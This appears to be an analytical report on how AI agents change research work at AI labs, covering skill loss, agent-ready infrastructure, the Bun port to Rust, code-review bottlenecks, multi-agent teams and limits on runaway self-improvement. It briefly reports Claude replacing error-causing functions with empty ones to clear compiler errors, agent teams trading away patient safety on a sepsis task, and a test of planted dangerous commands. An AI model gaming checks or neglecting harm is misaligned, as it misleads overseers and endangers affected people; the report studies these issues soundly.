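A researcher who treats the model's suggestions as advice still has to recognize the good ones, and heavy use of AI may weaken that ability. Anthropic calls this the paradox of supervision, because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. Unlike the time spent on checking, this problem doesn't slow adoption at first, but years later it could result in faults that nobody notices.

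Interviewees described how engineers might lose expertise by relying on AI. Debugging by hand forces engineers to read documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the problem, which teaches them how the whole system works. Claude often goes straight to the fault, so the engineer fixes the problem without learning much about the system. One person used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked AI how to use it, and could no longer recall the answers when talking with colleagues. A senior engineer thought the risk was greater for people early in their careers, who have not yet learned what a correct answer looks like.

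Other interviewees weren't worried. One said that trying out ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another said they had lost skills but no longer needed them and could probably regain them. Nobody tested these people's ability to find faults before and after they began using Claude, so the interviews show that some were concerned about a decline but can't confirm that one occurred. The concern persisted into 2026, when Anthropic quoted an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

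The main reply is that better models and automated checks make the old skills unnecessary. Several of Anthropic's engineers compared the change to earlier moves to higher-level programming languages, after which most programmers stopped managing memory by hand. One added that most engineers lost a deep understanding of memory as a result. The trade was worth it because compilers are reliable enough that programmers rarely inspect their output. Agents may reach that standard for routine code, where tests expose most faults, but they are further from it in experiments, where an outdated baseline or a badly chosen dataset produces no error message.

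Better models also give people less practice at finding faults. An engineer who checks ten tasks a week sees about three failures if the agent succeeds 70 percent of the time. At 98 percent, the engineer sees one failure every five weeks, and it is likely to be harder to spot than the agent's earlier ones.

Automated checks can take over some of this work, but people have to believe their warnings. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common reason people underuse automation, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the real problem is. Suppose 2 in 100 code changes contain a serious fault, and an automated reviewer flags 90 percent of the faulty changes and 10 percent of the sound ones. About one warning in six is real. If the agents improve until only 1 change in 200 is faulty, and the reviewer stays the same, only about one warning in 23 is real. Engineers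 who have learned to dismiss false alarms may dismiss the real warning too, so the reviewer has to raise fewer false alarms as the agents improve.

Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem by hand, even when they know Claude could do it, to keep up their skills. A lab could also plant known faults in agents' work and record how many each reviewer catches, to check whether reviewers are losing their skills. Each reviewer could use the same records to see whether they trust the agents too much.

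## Making research systems usable by AI agents

Engineers sometimes keep a task mainly because the AI lacks context, rather than because they distrust it. In one of Anthropic's 2025 interviews, an employee said the "cold start problem" was probably the biggest blocker at the time. The employee knew a lot about the team's codebase that Claude didn't know by default, and preferred doing the job to spending time on a perfect prompt.

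This was one person's view, and the models have improved a good deal since. But other staff described something similar. One said Claude had cut their dependence on their team by 80 percent, but the last 20 percent was crucial and they still took it to colleagues. Anthropic also cites research by METR, which found that AI helped less in large, complex codebases and in work that relies on unwritten knowledge.

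A new employee has a cold start too, but after three months of asking questions, they remember the answers. An agent starts each session with only the model's general knowledge and whatever it can look up, so somebody has to explain the team's practices again for every task. If each explanation takes 20 minutes and a researcher delegates six tasks a day, explaining takes two hours a day. Agent-legible infrastructure saves this time by keeping the answers where agents can find them, but people have to build it first.

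### What an agent needs to run one experiment

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test Beam's fading push on the three lowest rungs of the ladder and report whether it helps. It first has to learn the team's conventions, such as which training recipe is the current baseline and how large a difference counts as real. Teams often keep this knowledge in chat threads, scattered documents and people's memories. That is good enough for newcomers who can ask questions, but an agent needs short written rules, stored with the code, that somebody keeps up to date. Without them, it may compare the new method with last year's recipe, a mistake that Zhang and colleagues' agents often made.

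The agent should also find out whether anyone has tried the idea before. A successful experiment usually leaves a trace in the code, but a failed one may leave only an abandoned folder and a colleague's remark that it didn't work. A lab therefore has to build a searchable record of every run, including its settings, code version, result and the reason the team stopped. If the record leaves out failures, agents in several teams may repeat the same failed experiment. Each failure also needs a note on whether anyone ruled out a bug as the cause.

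OpenAI has built something similar for its business and product data. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions from 70,000 datasets and saves the corrections they give it. In one example, a user asked how many logged-in people had used image generation each day. The agent finished in 82 seconds with its saved corrections, but was still working after more than 22 minutes without them. The team that built the agent chose this example, so the time saved may not be typical.

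A researcher can launch runs by filling in a form on an internal web page or by copying a colleague's script and changing two lines. The agent needs commands that start, stop and compare runs, and if the lab doesn't provide them, the researcher has to do these steps for the agent. But providing more commands can also make things worse. Xu and colleagues first gave their agent every tool they had, and it got confused by tools that did nearly the same thing, so they removed some and merged others.

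People usually follow a run on a chart, but an agent needs logs it can search. For the fading push, the logs would include the loss on each rung, the load on every expert and any error messages. If the agent sees only a poor final score, it can't tell whether the idea was bad or the run restarted halfway through. It also needs to know when the measurements are faulty. When someone asked OpenAI's data agent why use of one product feature had dipped in December, the agent found that a logging fault had caused an undercount since November 13. From the usage numbers alone, it could easily have reported the dip as a real decline.

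Slow tests delay an agent more than a person who changes the code twice a day. If an agent revises its code 30 times, 12-minute checks take six hours in total, while one-minute checks take half an hour. A lab may already have thorough tests that run overnight, but it also needs a tiny training run that exercises the whole program in about a minute. Otherwise an agent may wait for hours, or send untested code to the GPUs and lose its place in the queue because of a typing error.

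When several agents work at once, each needs its own environment. People can share a codebase or a machine because they know what their colleagues are doing. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes setting many copies of Claude to work on the same files. Within about two minutes they were hiding, restoring and deleting one another's unsaved changes. Sumner told them to stop using the commands responsible and later divided them among four separate copies of the code. Some tests used so much memory and disk space that instructions weren't enough, so Sumner also set limits that the operating system enforced. The machine still crashed several times. In research, agents might interfere with one another without crashing anything. For example, one could change a shared baseline while another was measuring against it, and both would report normal-looking results.

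The last two requirements are permissions and a computing budget. A researcher's account often gives access to far more than one experiment requires, and the lab relies on the researcher's judgment to avoid misusing it. An agent testing the fading push should be able to read the baseline and write to its own copy of the code, but it doesn't need access to the main training run. If the lab can't restrict access this narrowly, it has to approve each of the agent's steps or accept that a mistaken command could do a lot of damage.

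Labs already give teams quotas of GPU time. An agent needs its own quota and a program that stops it at the limit. Without them, it will either ask a person before every run or crowd out everyone else's runs. The quota has to limit GPU time rather than the number of runs, because runs higher on the ladder use far more computing power than lower ones.

A gap in any one of these eight things can bring a person back into the experiment. If each of them works 95 percent of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all eight work is

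0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

A third of the experiments would still stop until someone stepped in. A lab that has done most of the preparation may therefore still miss much of the benefit.

### How OpenAI's engineers rebuilt a codebase around agents

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is the most detailed account of this work from inside a lab, though it is about a software product, not research. In late August 2025, three OpenAI engineers started with an empty repository and a rule that no person would write any code. Lopopolo reports that five months later Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written about a million lines, and hundreds of people inside the company had used the product. The "harness" is everything around the model that lets it work, such as its tools, instructions and tests.

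Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on an "underspecified" environment rather than Codex's abilities. The engineers couldn't fix the code themselves, so after each failure they had to work out what Codex was missing and have Codex build it.

The team first put all its guidance into one large instruction file. The file left Codex less room for the task and the code, soon went out of date, and was hard to check with a program. The team replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines that points to a folder of designs, plans, past decisions and known defects. Automated checks confirm that the documents are current and linked correctly. Another agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

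The engineers also let Codex see the product running. Each change gets its own copy of the application, with its own logs and performance figures, and the system deletes the copy when the task is done. Codex can click through the application, reproduce a bug and confirm that a fix works. It can also time the program, which makes it practical to ask for a startup time under 800 milliseconds. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that the logging system took about half an afternoon of his time.

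Other changes restricted what Codex could write. The team divided each part of the product into fixed layers and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. Programs called linters reject code that breaks these rules, and their error messages include instructions for fixing it. Lopopolo says that companies usually put off such a strict design until they have hundreds of engineers. The team started with it because Codex copies the patterns it finds, including bad ones.

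Even so, the code deteriorated. For a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up code written by Codex. The engineers then wrote their standards into the repository and had agents check for violations on a regular schedule. Engineers could review most of the resulting corrections in under a minute.

The tokens were also expensive. Lopopolo recommends using a billion tokens a day, which Latent Space estimates would cost roughly $2,000 to $3,000 a day. Lopopolo's team had no internal limit on its token use, an advantage few outside companies have.

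Most human review now happens after a change has gone into the product, if it happens at all. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that mistakes are easy to correct, while waiting for review holds up too much work. That may be true of an internal product in testing, but it is a poor rule for the code used in a main training run.

An established research codebase would also be harder to rebuild. When a new version of Codex became less likely to wait for slow commands, the team switched build systems several times within a week, until the program built in under a minute. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he wouldn't expect to do this in a codebase "where people have opinions". He also warns that Codex's ability to handle a whole feature depends heavily on the team's repository and shouldn't be expected elsewhere without similar investment.

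A commentary on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, describes such systems as attempts to make developers' experience explicit, and argues that they "can only go so far". It says a good harness can direct people's attention to where it matters most, and doesn't have to remove them from the process. A lab might, for example, automate everything between the request to test the fading push and the finished table of results, but leave a person to decide whether the idea deserves a larger run.

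### How far tests made the Bun port possible

Most labs can't start with an empty repository, so it matters whether agents can also rework an old one. The best-documented test so far is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Sumner, who created Bun and joined Anthropic when it bought the project in December 2025, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The old code was 535,496 lines long, not counting comments. In May 2026 Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model, which finished the port in 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

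Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run unchanged on the old and new versions. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Willison (2026), an independent programmer who writes about AI tools, calls this test suite crucial to the port because it defined what the new version had to do. Two days after the new version's first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, and says nobody skipped or deleted any.

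The tests weren't much help at first, because Claude translated all 1,448 files before any of the new code worked. It relied instead on the old program, which showed exactly what every function should do, and on a guide for translating Zig into Rust. The Rust compiler then produced a list of about 16,000 errors to fix. But a compiler doesn't check whether a program does its job, and at one point Claude got rid of errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones. Sumner told the agents that reviewed the code to reject such workarounds, and tests that used those functions would also have exposed them.

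Without the tests, Claude could probably still have produced a million lines of plausible Rust in a few days, but Sumner would have had no quick way to check whether they worked. The 11 days don't include the years people spent writing the tests. A company without a comparable test suite would have to write one first, and that might take longer than the port.

The port passed every test, and Sumner had read much of the code and had at least two other copies of Claude review each change. Even so, he lists 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed by the team. In one, an instruction sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the program worked during development but broke for users. In another, a temporary value that Claude had left in place cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Still,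 19 known faults is few for a program of this size, and Anthropic was confident enough to put the new version into Claude Code in June. Willison found a version of Bun that hadn't yet been released in his own copy of Claude Code.

A lab could use the same approach to rewrite its training program. The new version should follow the old loss curve to within the usual noise when given the same random numbers and data. This supports the early-adopter view, because it suggests that agents can remove some of the old, tangled code that slows other organizations down. It is much weaker evidence about research itself, because a port is correct if it behaves like the original, but researchers testing whether the fading push improves a model have no original to compare with.

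### Why the investment first looks like a loss

The work of writing guides, tests and records is a complementary investment that measures of research output usually leave out. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the same problem in national statistics. In the model, firms that adopt a broadly useful technology such as computing also have to invest in intangible assets, such as new procedures and skills. At first the statistics count the hours people spend creating these assets but not the assets themselves, so productivity growth looks lower than it is. Later the assets help to produce things that the statistics do count, and growth looks higher than it is. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

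Take a lab with 100 researchers who each produce one unit of research per quarter. If 15 of them spend a quarter making the lab's systems usable by agents, the lab produces 85 units that anyone counts, and its researchers look 15 percent less productive. If the new systems are worth what they cost, its real output is

85 + 15 = 100

In the next quarter, the 15 return to research and the new systems raise everyone's output by 10 percent, to 110 units. Compared with the quarter before, output has risen by

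110 / 85 − 1 ≈ 29 percent

although it is only 10 percent higher than it was originally. Even 10 percent is too generous if the systems wear out. Suppose a third of the guides and records go stale during the quarter. The lab has then used up 5 of the 15 units it invested, so its net output is 105. A lab that announces a sudden acceleration may partly be describing the end of a costly reorganization, which it needs about a quarter and a half of such gains to pay for, or longer once it also pays for upkeep.

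The choice of measure can hide the dip. Tests and guides add lines to a codebase, so a lab that counts merged lines of code might see that number rise in a quarter when it does less research.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures once they counted intangible assets related to computer hardware and software. Such hidden investment can therefore be large, but the estimate covers a whole economy over decades and can't be used to predict how long a lab's dip will last.

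Lopopolo's project gives a rough idea of how short the initial slowdown can be. He told Latent Space that for the first month and a half he worked ten times more slowly than he would have by hand, but he estimates that the whole five-month project took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. If both estimates are right, the team worked about 14 times as fast as by hand during the remaining three and a half months. OpenAI released several better models during the project, so the harness can't account for all of that speedup. The estimates are also Lopopolo's own, and no second team built the same product by hand for comparison.

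A dip in output also doesn't prove that a lab is investing wisely. Output would fall to the same 85 units if the 15 researchers wrote guides that no agent ever used. The lab can tell whether the investment was useful only by whether output later rises.

### Letting agents do the preparation

The 15 researchers may not be necessary if agents can do most of the work. Meta (2026) tried this with a data-processing system of more than 4,100 files because its coding agents weren't making useful edits quickly enough. More than 50 specialized agents read every file and wrote 59 short guides, which increased the share of code modules covered by guides from 5 percent to 100 percent.

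According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, Codex examines OpenAI's important data tables every day, reads the code that produces them and records who owns them, what they depend on and which other tables resemble them. Two engineers is a small team for a tool that serves 4,000 people.

If agents did two thirds of the work in the earlier example, only 5 researchers would have to leave their projects, and measured output would fall to 95 units instead of 85. But Meta's 100 percent counts every module that has a guide, whether or not the guide is correct. Somebody still has to check the guides, since a wrong rule can mislead every agent that reads it.

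Agents also can't document what they can't find out. An agent can work out from the code what a setting does, but it can't discover that a colleague tried a higher value in March and the run became unstable unless someone recorded it. Xu and colleagues let their agent search OpenAI's chats and documents, which recovers some of this knowledge, but they still rely on experts to explain what certain tables mean and what is wrong with them.

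But getting this knowledge out of people's heads may not take long. Before the Bun port, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the project's habits from one language to the other, and Claude turned the conversation into the translation guide. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner read the results. A lab could interview its researchers the same way. Interviewing 100 people for three hours each would take 300 hours, much less than 15 people working for a quarter. The interviews would miss whatever people forgot to mention, and Sumner knew his project unusually well.

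### Whether better models will need less of it

A more capable model can also work out more for itself, so it needs less explanation. When Anthropic's training jobs were crashing, Claude found the faulty debugging flag without anyone having documented it. But it still needed access to the machines, including commands, readable logs and permissions.

Some preparation can become a burden. Xu and colleagues found that very detailed instructions made their agent's answers worse, because questions that looked alike often needed different treatment. The agent did better when they described the goal and let the model choose how to reach it. A lab that spends three months writing step-by-step instructions for today's model may have to delete many of them for the next one.

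New models can also create work. Lopopolo's team had to speed up a working build system because an improved Codex behaved differently. A lab that releases a model every few months may have to make such adjustments more often than a bank that changes suppliers once a year, though the lab's staff can start before the release.

Tests and records should keep their value for longer. Even a very intelligent model can't look up an experiment that nobody recorded. It can repeat the experiment, which takes little compute on the lowest rung of the ladder but a great deal near full size. So the cold start will probably shrink fastest for questions that an agent can answer by reading code or running small tests, and last longest for knowledge that came from large runs.

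### What agents aren't allowed to see

Sometimes a lab doesn't want an agent to have information that the agent could use, because the lab's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. An agent that could search every team's experiments would be very useful to researchers, but a thief who gained control of it could use it to steal those methods.

OpenAI's data agent can read only the tables that its user may read. If the user lacks access, the agent tells them or uses other data they may see. This is a sensible way to protect the data, but two employees who ask the same question can get answers from different sources. In research, an agent could conclude that nobody had tried the fading push when another team had tested it and restricted the results. The lab could let the agent see that a restricted experiment exists without showing the details, but even its existence can reveal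 what a team is working on.

Saved corrections raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's agent can keep a correction for one user or share it with everyone. Sharing it means the next person doesn't have to correct the agent again, but a correction from a secret experiment may reveal the result. Someone who understands both the research and the security rules has to decide which corrections can be shared.

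Rules from outside a lab can also interrupt the work. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls meeting Sumner when US export controls had made Fable, the model used for the port, unavailable. If a team loses the model it fitted its instructions and tools to, it has to adapt them to another model or wait for access to return.

Hospitals face similar limits with patient records, although the law sets many of their rules. A lab sets more of its own rules and could relax them in a day. But the more experiments its agents can access, the more the lab could lose if someone steals an agent's credentials.

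## Redesigning research workflows and managing the change

Once agents can run experiments on their own, they produce more work than the people around them can handle. Suppose an experiment takes four days of work and has to be handed to an engineer, a code reviewer and whoever approves the GPU time. If each handover adds a day's wait, the experiment takes seven days. An agent that cuts the work to one day brings the total down to four days, three of them spent waiting. A faster agent could save at most one more day, while removing two handovers would save two.

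OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort. At Anthropic, the delay has already moved to code review.

### Why a review queue can grow so suddenly

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported in March that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. A simple model of a queue explains why the delay can grow much faster than the workload. If changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, then

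average time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where the time includes both waiting and review. A team that can review 10 changes a day and receives 5 needs 0.2 days for each on average. With 9 arrivals a day it needs 1 day, and with 9.9 it needs 10 days. The workload hasn't quite doubled, but the delay is 50 times as long. If arrivals triple from 5 to 15, the backlog grows by five changes every day and never settles.

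The same steepness means that a small increase in capacity can greatly reduce delays. If the team with 9.9 arrivals a day could review 11 changes instead of 10, the average time would fall from 10 days to less than one. But reviewers can also raise their capacity by reading less carefully, in which case the figures no longer show a queue but more faults get through.

Ordinary software firms have run into the same problem. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that after engineers at the software company Assembled adopted coding agents, they felt much faster but merged only slightly more changes, and the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16. Engineering Leadership's *Code Review is the New Bottleneck For Engineering Teams* cites data from 4,800 teams in which agents' changes waited 5.3 times as long for a reviewer as changes made without AI. One reason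 may be that engineers dread reading AI-generated code, as the newsletter suggests, though agents' changes may also be larger.

Review slows Anthropic down, but its output has still risen. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR explains why in a personal analysis that some colleagues disagree with. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only this half. If every line of code required a fixed amount of other work, Amdahl's law would limit them to twice as much code, even if coding were instantaneous. Code output per person rose eightfold, so people must now be producing more code for each hour of other work. Some of this code is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a chart of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

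### More ideas than a lab can pursue

Anthropic says it has a similar surplus outside engineering, where employees working with its models have produced far more ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. The delay used to come from making these things and now comes from choosing among them.

A lab that can pursue 10 projects a month turns down half of them if staff propose 20 and nine in ten if they propose 100, and somebody has to read all 100. The larger set probably contains better ideas, but the lab benefits only if it can recognize them, because choosing at random from 100 proposals is no better than choosing at random from 20.

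Anthropic's Claude Code team settles some of these choices by trial. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat Wu said that new features go to Anthropic's own staff first, and the team releases only those that enough people keep using. This is practical because turning an idea into a working feature now takes perhaps a week, down from six to twelve months. Researchers can try out small changes to a model on the lower rungs of a ladder in much the same way. But they can't choose between two lines of research by seeing which one their colleagues keep using.

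### Reviewing less, or letting Claude approve

A lab can shorten the review queue by deciding which changes a person has to read. According to Wu and Shihipar, the most important parts of Claude Code have owners who must approve every change. One such part is the system prompt, the standing instructions the program gives the model. Claude is increasingly the only reviewer for the outer layers of the product.

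The team took more than six months to reach this point. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped reviewing files where Claude had caught every problem. When a faulty change causes an incident, the team adds the change to the test cases for future versions of the automated reviewer.

In the queue model, if 60 percent of the 9.9 daily changes no longer need a person, the average time for the remaining 4 or so falls from 10 days to roughly 4 hours. The effect in practice may be smaller. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes a pilot at the hotel software company Mews that let reviewers skip the line-by-line reading of low-risk changes. The wait at the 75th percentile fell from 70 hours to 44.

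A risky change can look harmless. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that seemed routine but would have broken the service's authentication. The automated reviewer caught it, and the engineer admitted they would have missed it. The formula for the fading push is just as short, but it affects the whole main training run. A lab therefore has to sort changes by what they affect rather than by length.

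In March, Claude commented on nearly every code change at Anthropic, but only people could approve changes. Removing that human approval may matter less than it seems. Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before many commands, and they approved 97 percent of the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted, while an automated check caught 89 percent. Approving a command isn't the same as reviewing code, and a lab's engineers are probably more attentive than paid testers. But some code review has become a formality too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* relays anecdotes about developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments.

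People who approve code also learn how it works, which they need to know when it fails. O'Reilly reports that, at least for now, Anthropic makes the engineer who requests a change responsible for it and expects them to understand every line. Wu explained that junior engineers would otherwise send senior ones large amounts of poorly tested code. Claude can still approve changes under this rule, because it replaces only the second reader. But the speed at which engineers can read their own changes still limits how much code the lab can produce.

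### Fewer handovers and more agents per person

Agents also let one person do work that used to need several specialists. In the 2025 interviews, an engineer told Anthropic that building, scheduling meetings and revising, which once took a couple of weeks, could take a couple of hours in a single session. Willison notes that when code takes so little time to write, waiting for someone else's decision becomes a much more noticeable delay.

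Smaller teams reduce this waiting, but they also remove people who might have objected. If one scientist designs the test of the fading push, has an agent code it and interprets the result alone, no engineer is there to ask why the baseline is last year's recipe.

A researcher can also direct several agents at once, and OpenAI reports that a growing number run four or more at their daily peak, counting agents that other agents launched. The researcher's attention limits how many they can direct. If each agent works for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of guidance, one person can keep six busy. With 60 agents, they would have only one minute an hour for each, which is too little to check anything difficult. Sumner could direct up to 64 agents during the Bun port because tests, a compiler and other agents did most of the checking.

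### When nobody on a team of agents feels responsible

A lab that wants to use more agents than people can direct has to let some agents coordinate others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000.

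No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even without a single false alarm, the average cost would have been

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs. In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

The teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than with a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models but 5 points or less for the two weakest. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A lab therefore can't assume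 that a better model will make a safer team, or judge a team's safety from one task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors. This is good evidence for the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a team that gave safety less weight for some other reason might also test less. For the recommender, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap with only one model, Opus 4.7.

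Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped two of the stronger models somewhat on the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and made one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. Making one agent responsible led to more testing and fixing, while the written requirements seem to have made the agents more cautious in general. A similar combination also worked best when teams of agents wrote consulting proposals.

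The study tested only Claude models and chose tasks where earlier work had found a gap, so the gap may be smaller in everyday work. It didn't include research experiments, though the same problem could easily arise there. One agent might prepare the data for the fading push, another write the code and a third draw the charts, without any of them checking whether the comparison is fair. Making one agent responsible for the whole comparison would take the lab very little extra work.

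### Who gets the computing time

Agents also increase the competition for GPUs. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. A committee can compare all requests, but as they multiply, teams will also have to wait for its decisions. Fixed budgets for each team avoid most of the waiting, but two teams may run the same test while a third lacks the compute for a better one. A lab could also have a program rank requests by the gains predicted from small experiments, which would be fast but would reject methods that work only on large models.

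In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert includes such decisions among three frictions he expects to prevent runaway progress. He argues that runaway self-improvement would have to proceed without people, produce larger gains each time and lose no efficiency along the way. He expects so much loss that progress will look more linear than exponential.

The first friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. The second is that each additional agent contributes less, because similar models propose similar solutions and all depend on the same few experts. Lambert thinks that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, that only some people gain more from 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 tasks a day. The third friction is internal politics. People at the top will keep deciding who gets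 resources, and he doubts they will let models spend billions of dollars on experiments by themselves.

The evidence for the first friction is fairly good. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents handled the engineering well but chose poor experiments. The second is harder to test. OpenAI's average of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is still in the range where Lambert expects large gains. The Bun port suggests that the limit depends on how easily someone can check the work, so it may be much higher for engineering than for open-ended research.

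Lambert himself says the third friction isn't substantial, and OpenAI's experience supports him. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI can evidently move computing power quickly when one use becomes unavailable. However, that is easier than settling a dispute between two teams that want the same chips, and the replacement experiments may not have been as valuable.

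Leaders also have a growing incentive to favor research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If agents double the effective amount of labor, an extra GPU contributes about 1.46 times (2^0.55) as much to progress as before. A lab then has more reason to move chips from other uses to its researchers.

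A small delay can still become important as everything else speeds up. If leaders need two weeks to agree on plans for a model that otherwise takes 24 weeks to develop, their decision takes 8 percent of the total time. If agents cut the 24 weeks to 6, the same decision takes 25 percent. Politics is therefore a weak reason to expect slow progress now, but a better reason to doubt that labs will soon remove people from the process altogether, which runaway self-improvement requires.

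### Targets, roles and lost conversations

Managers can try to speed up adoption by requiring it. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI worked under an extreme mandate, a ban on writing code by hand. The ban forced the engineers to improve Codex's tools and instructions, but their first month and a half was slow, and a lab could hardly accept such a slowdown in the middle of a training run. A minimum number of agent sessions per week would be easier to introduce, but employees could meet that target by asking agents for things nobody needs.

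Rewarding volume creates the same problem. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write, which is sensible because AI can inflate the count. Kwa cites an early-2025 trial in which METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. Among the ten developers with both kinds of task, tasks done with AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines as tasks done without it. A manager who paid by the line would have rewarded that difference whether or not the code did more. Removing the reward doesn't completely solve the problem. Kwa points out that people may also produce unnecessary code because making it with AI is fun.

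Jobs have changed as well. One engineer Anthropic interviewed in 2025 estimated that at least 70 percent of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. Wu says the product managers on the Claude Code team now also work as engineers and designers. Some people like the change because they care more about the result than about writing code. Others miss writing code, and one said that spending the day prompting Claude wasn't very fun or fulfilling. A lab that needs careful reviewers has reason to worry if its engineers find reviewing dull.

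Employees also ask one another for help less often. One estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions now went to Claude. About half of the interviewees said that collaboration within their team hadn't changed, but others had less contact with colleagues. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked them fewer questions, but admitted that the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. In 2026, another employee described the old way of working as a "gift economy of small favors", in which each favor made colleagues a little more aware of one another.

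This loss can make work lonelier and also slow research. Someone who helps a colleague with a script learns what the colleague is trying to do, and can mention related work that nobody wrote down.

Anthropic has partly brought these exchanges back with Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in shared Slack channels, where colleagues can watch and join in. Shihipar says people learn from seeing how others use it. But Claude Tag can also respond to bug reports without being asked, and by July 2026 it was responsible for 65 percent of the changes Anthropic's product engineering team merged. This adds to the code that people or other copies of Claude have to review.

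### Whether labs fix bottlenecks faster

Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become the most important skill for any organization. A supporter of the early-adopter view could reply that labs already have this skill, so none of these difficulties will delay them for long.

Anthropic's response to the review bottleneck gives this reply some support. The share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16 percent before it introduced the automated reviewer to 54 percent by March 2026. An automated review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. By July, the Claude Code team was letting Claude review some changes alone. Yet Anthropic still described human review as a new bottleneck in its account of the company as of May. Code output per person had kept rising, from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second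 quarter, so engineers and agents were producing more code to review even as Anthropic added review capacity.

Other firms have tried similar remedies. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that Salesforce had to rethink its review process after the volume of code rose by about 30 percent and individual changes often exceeded 1,000 lines. Assembled built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes, and Mews tried sorting changes by risk. Labs therefore don't seem to have found a solution that ordinary firms missed. But Anthropic has kept working through a far larger increase in code than Salesforce reported, which suggests it can adapt further, though not necessarily sooner. A direct comparison would need figures for how long changes wait at the labs, and Anthropic hasn't published any.

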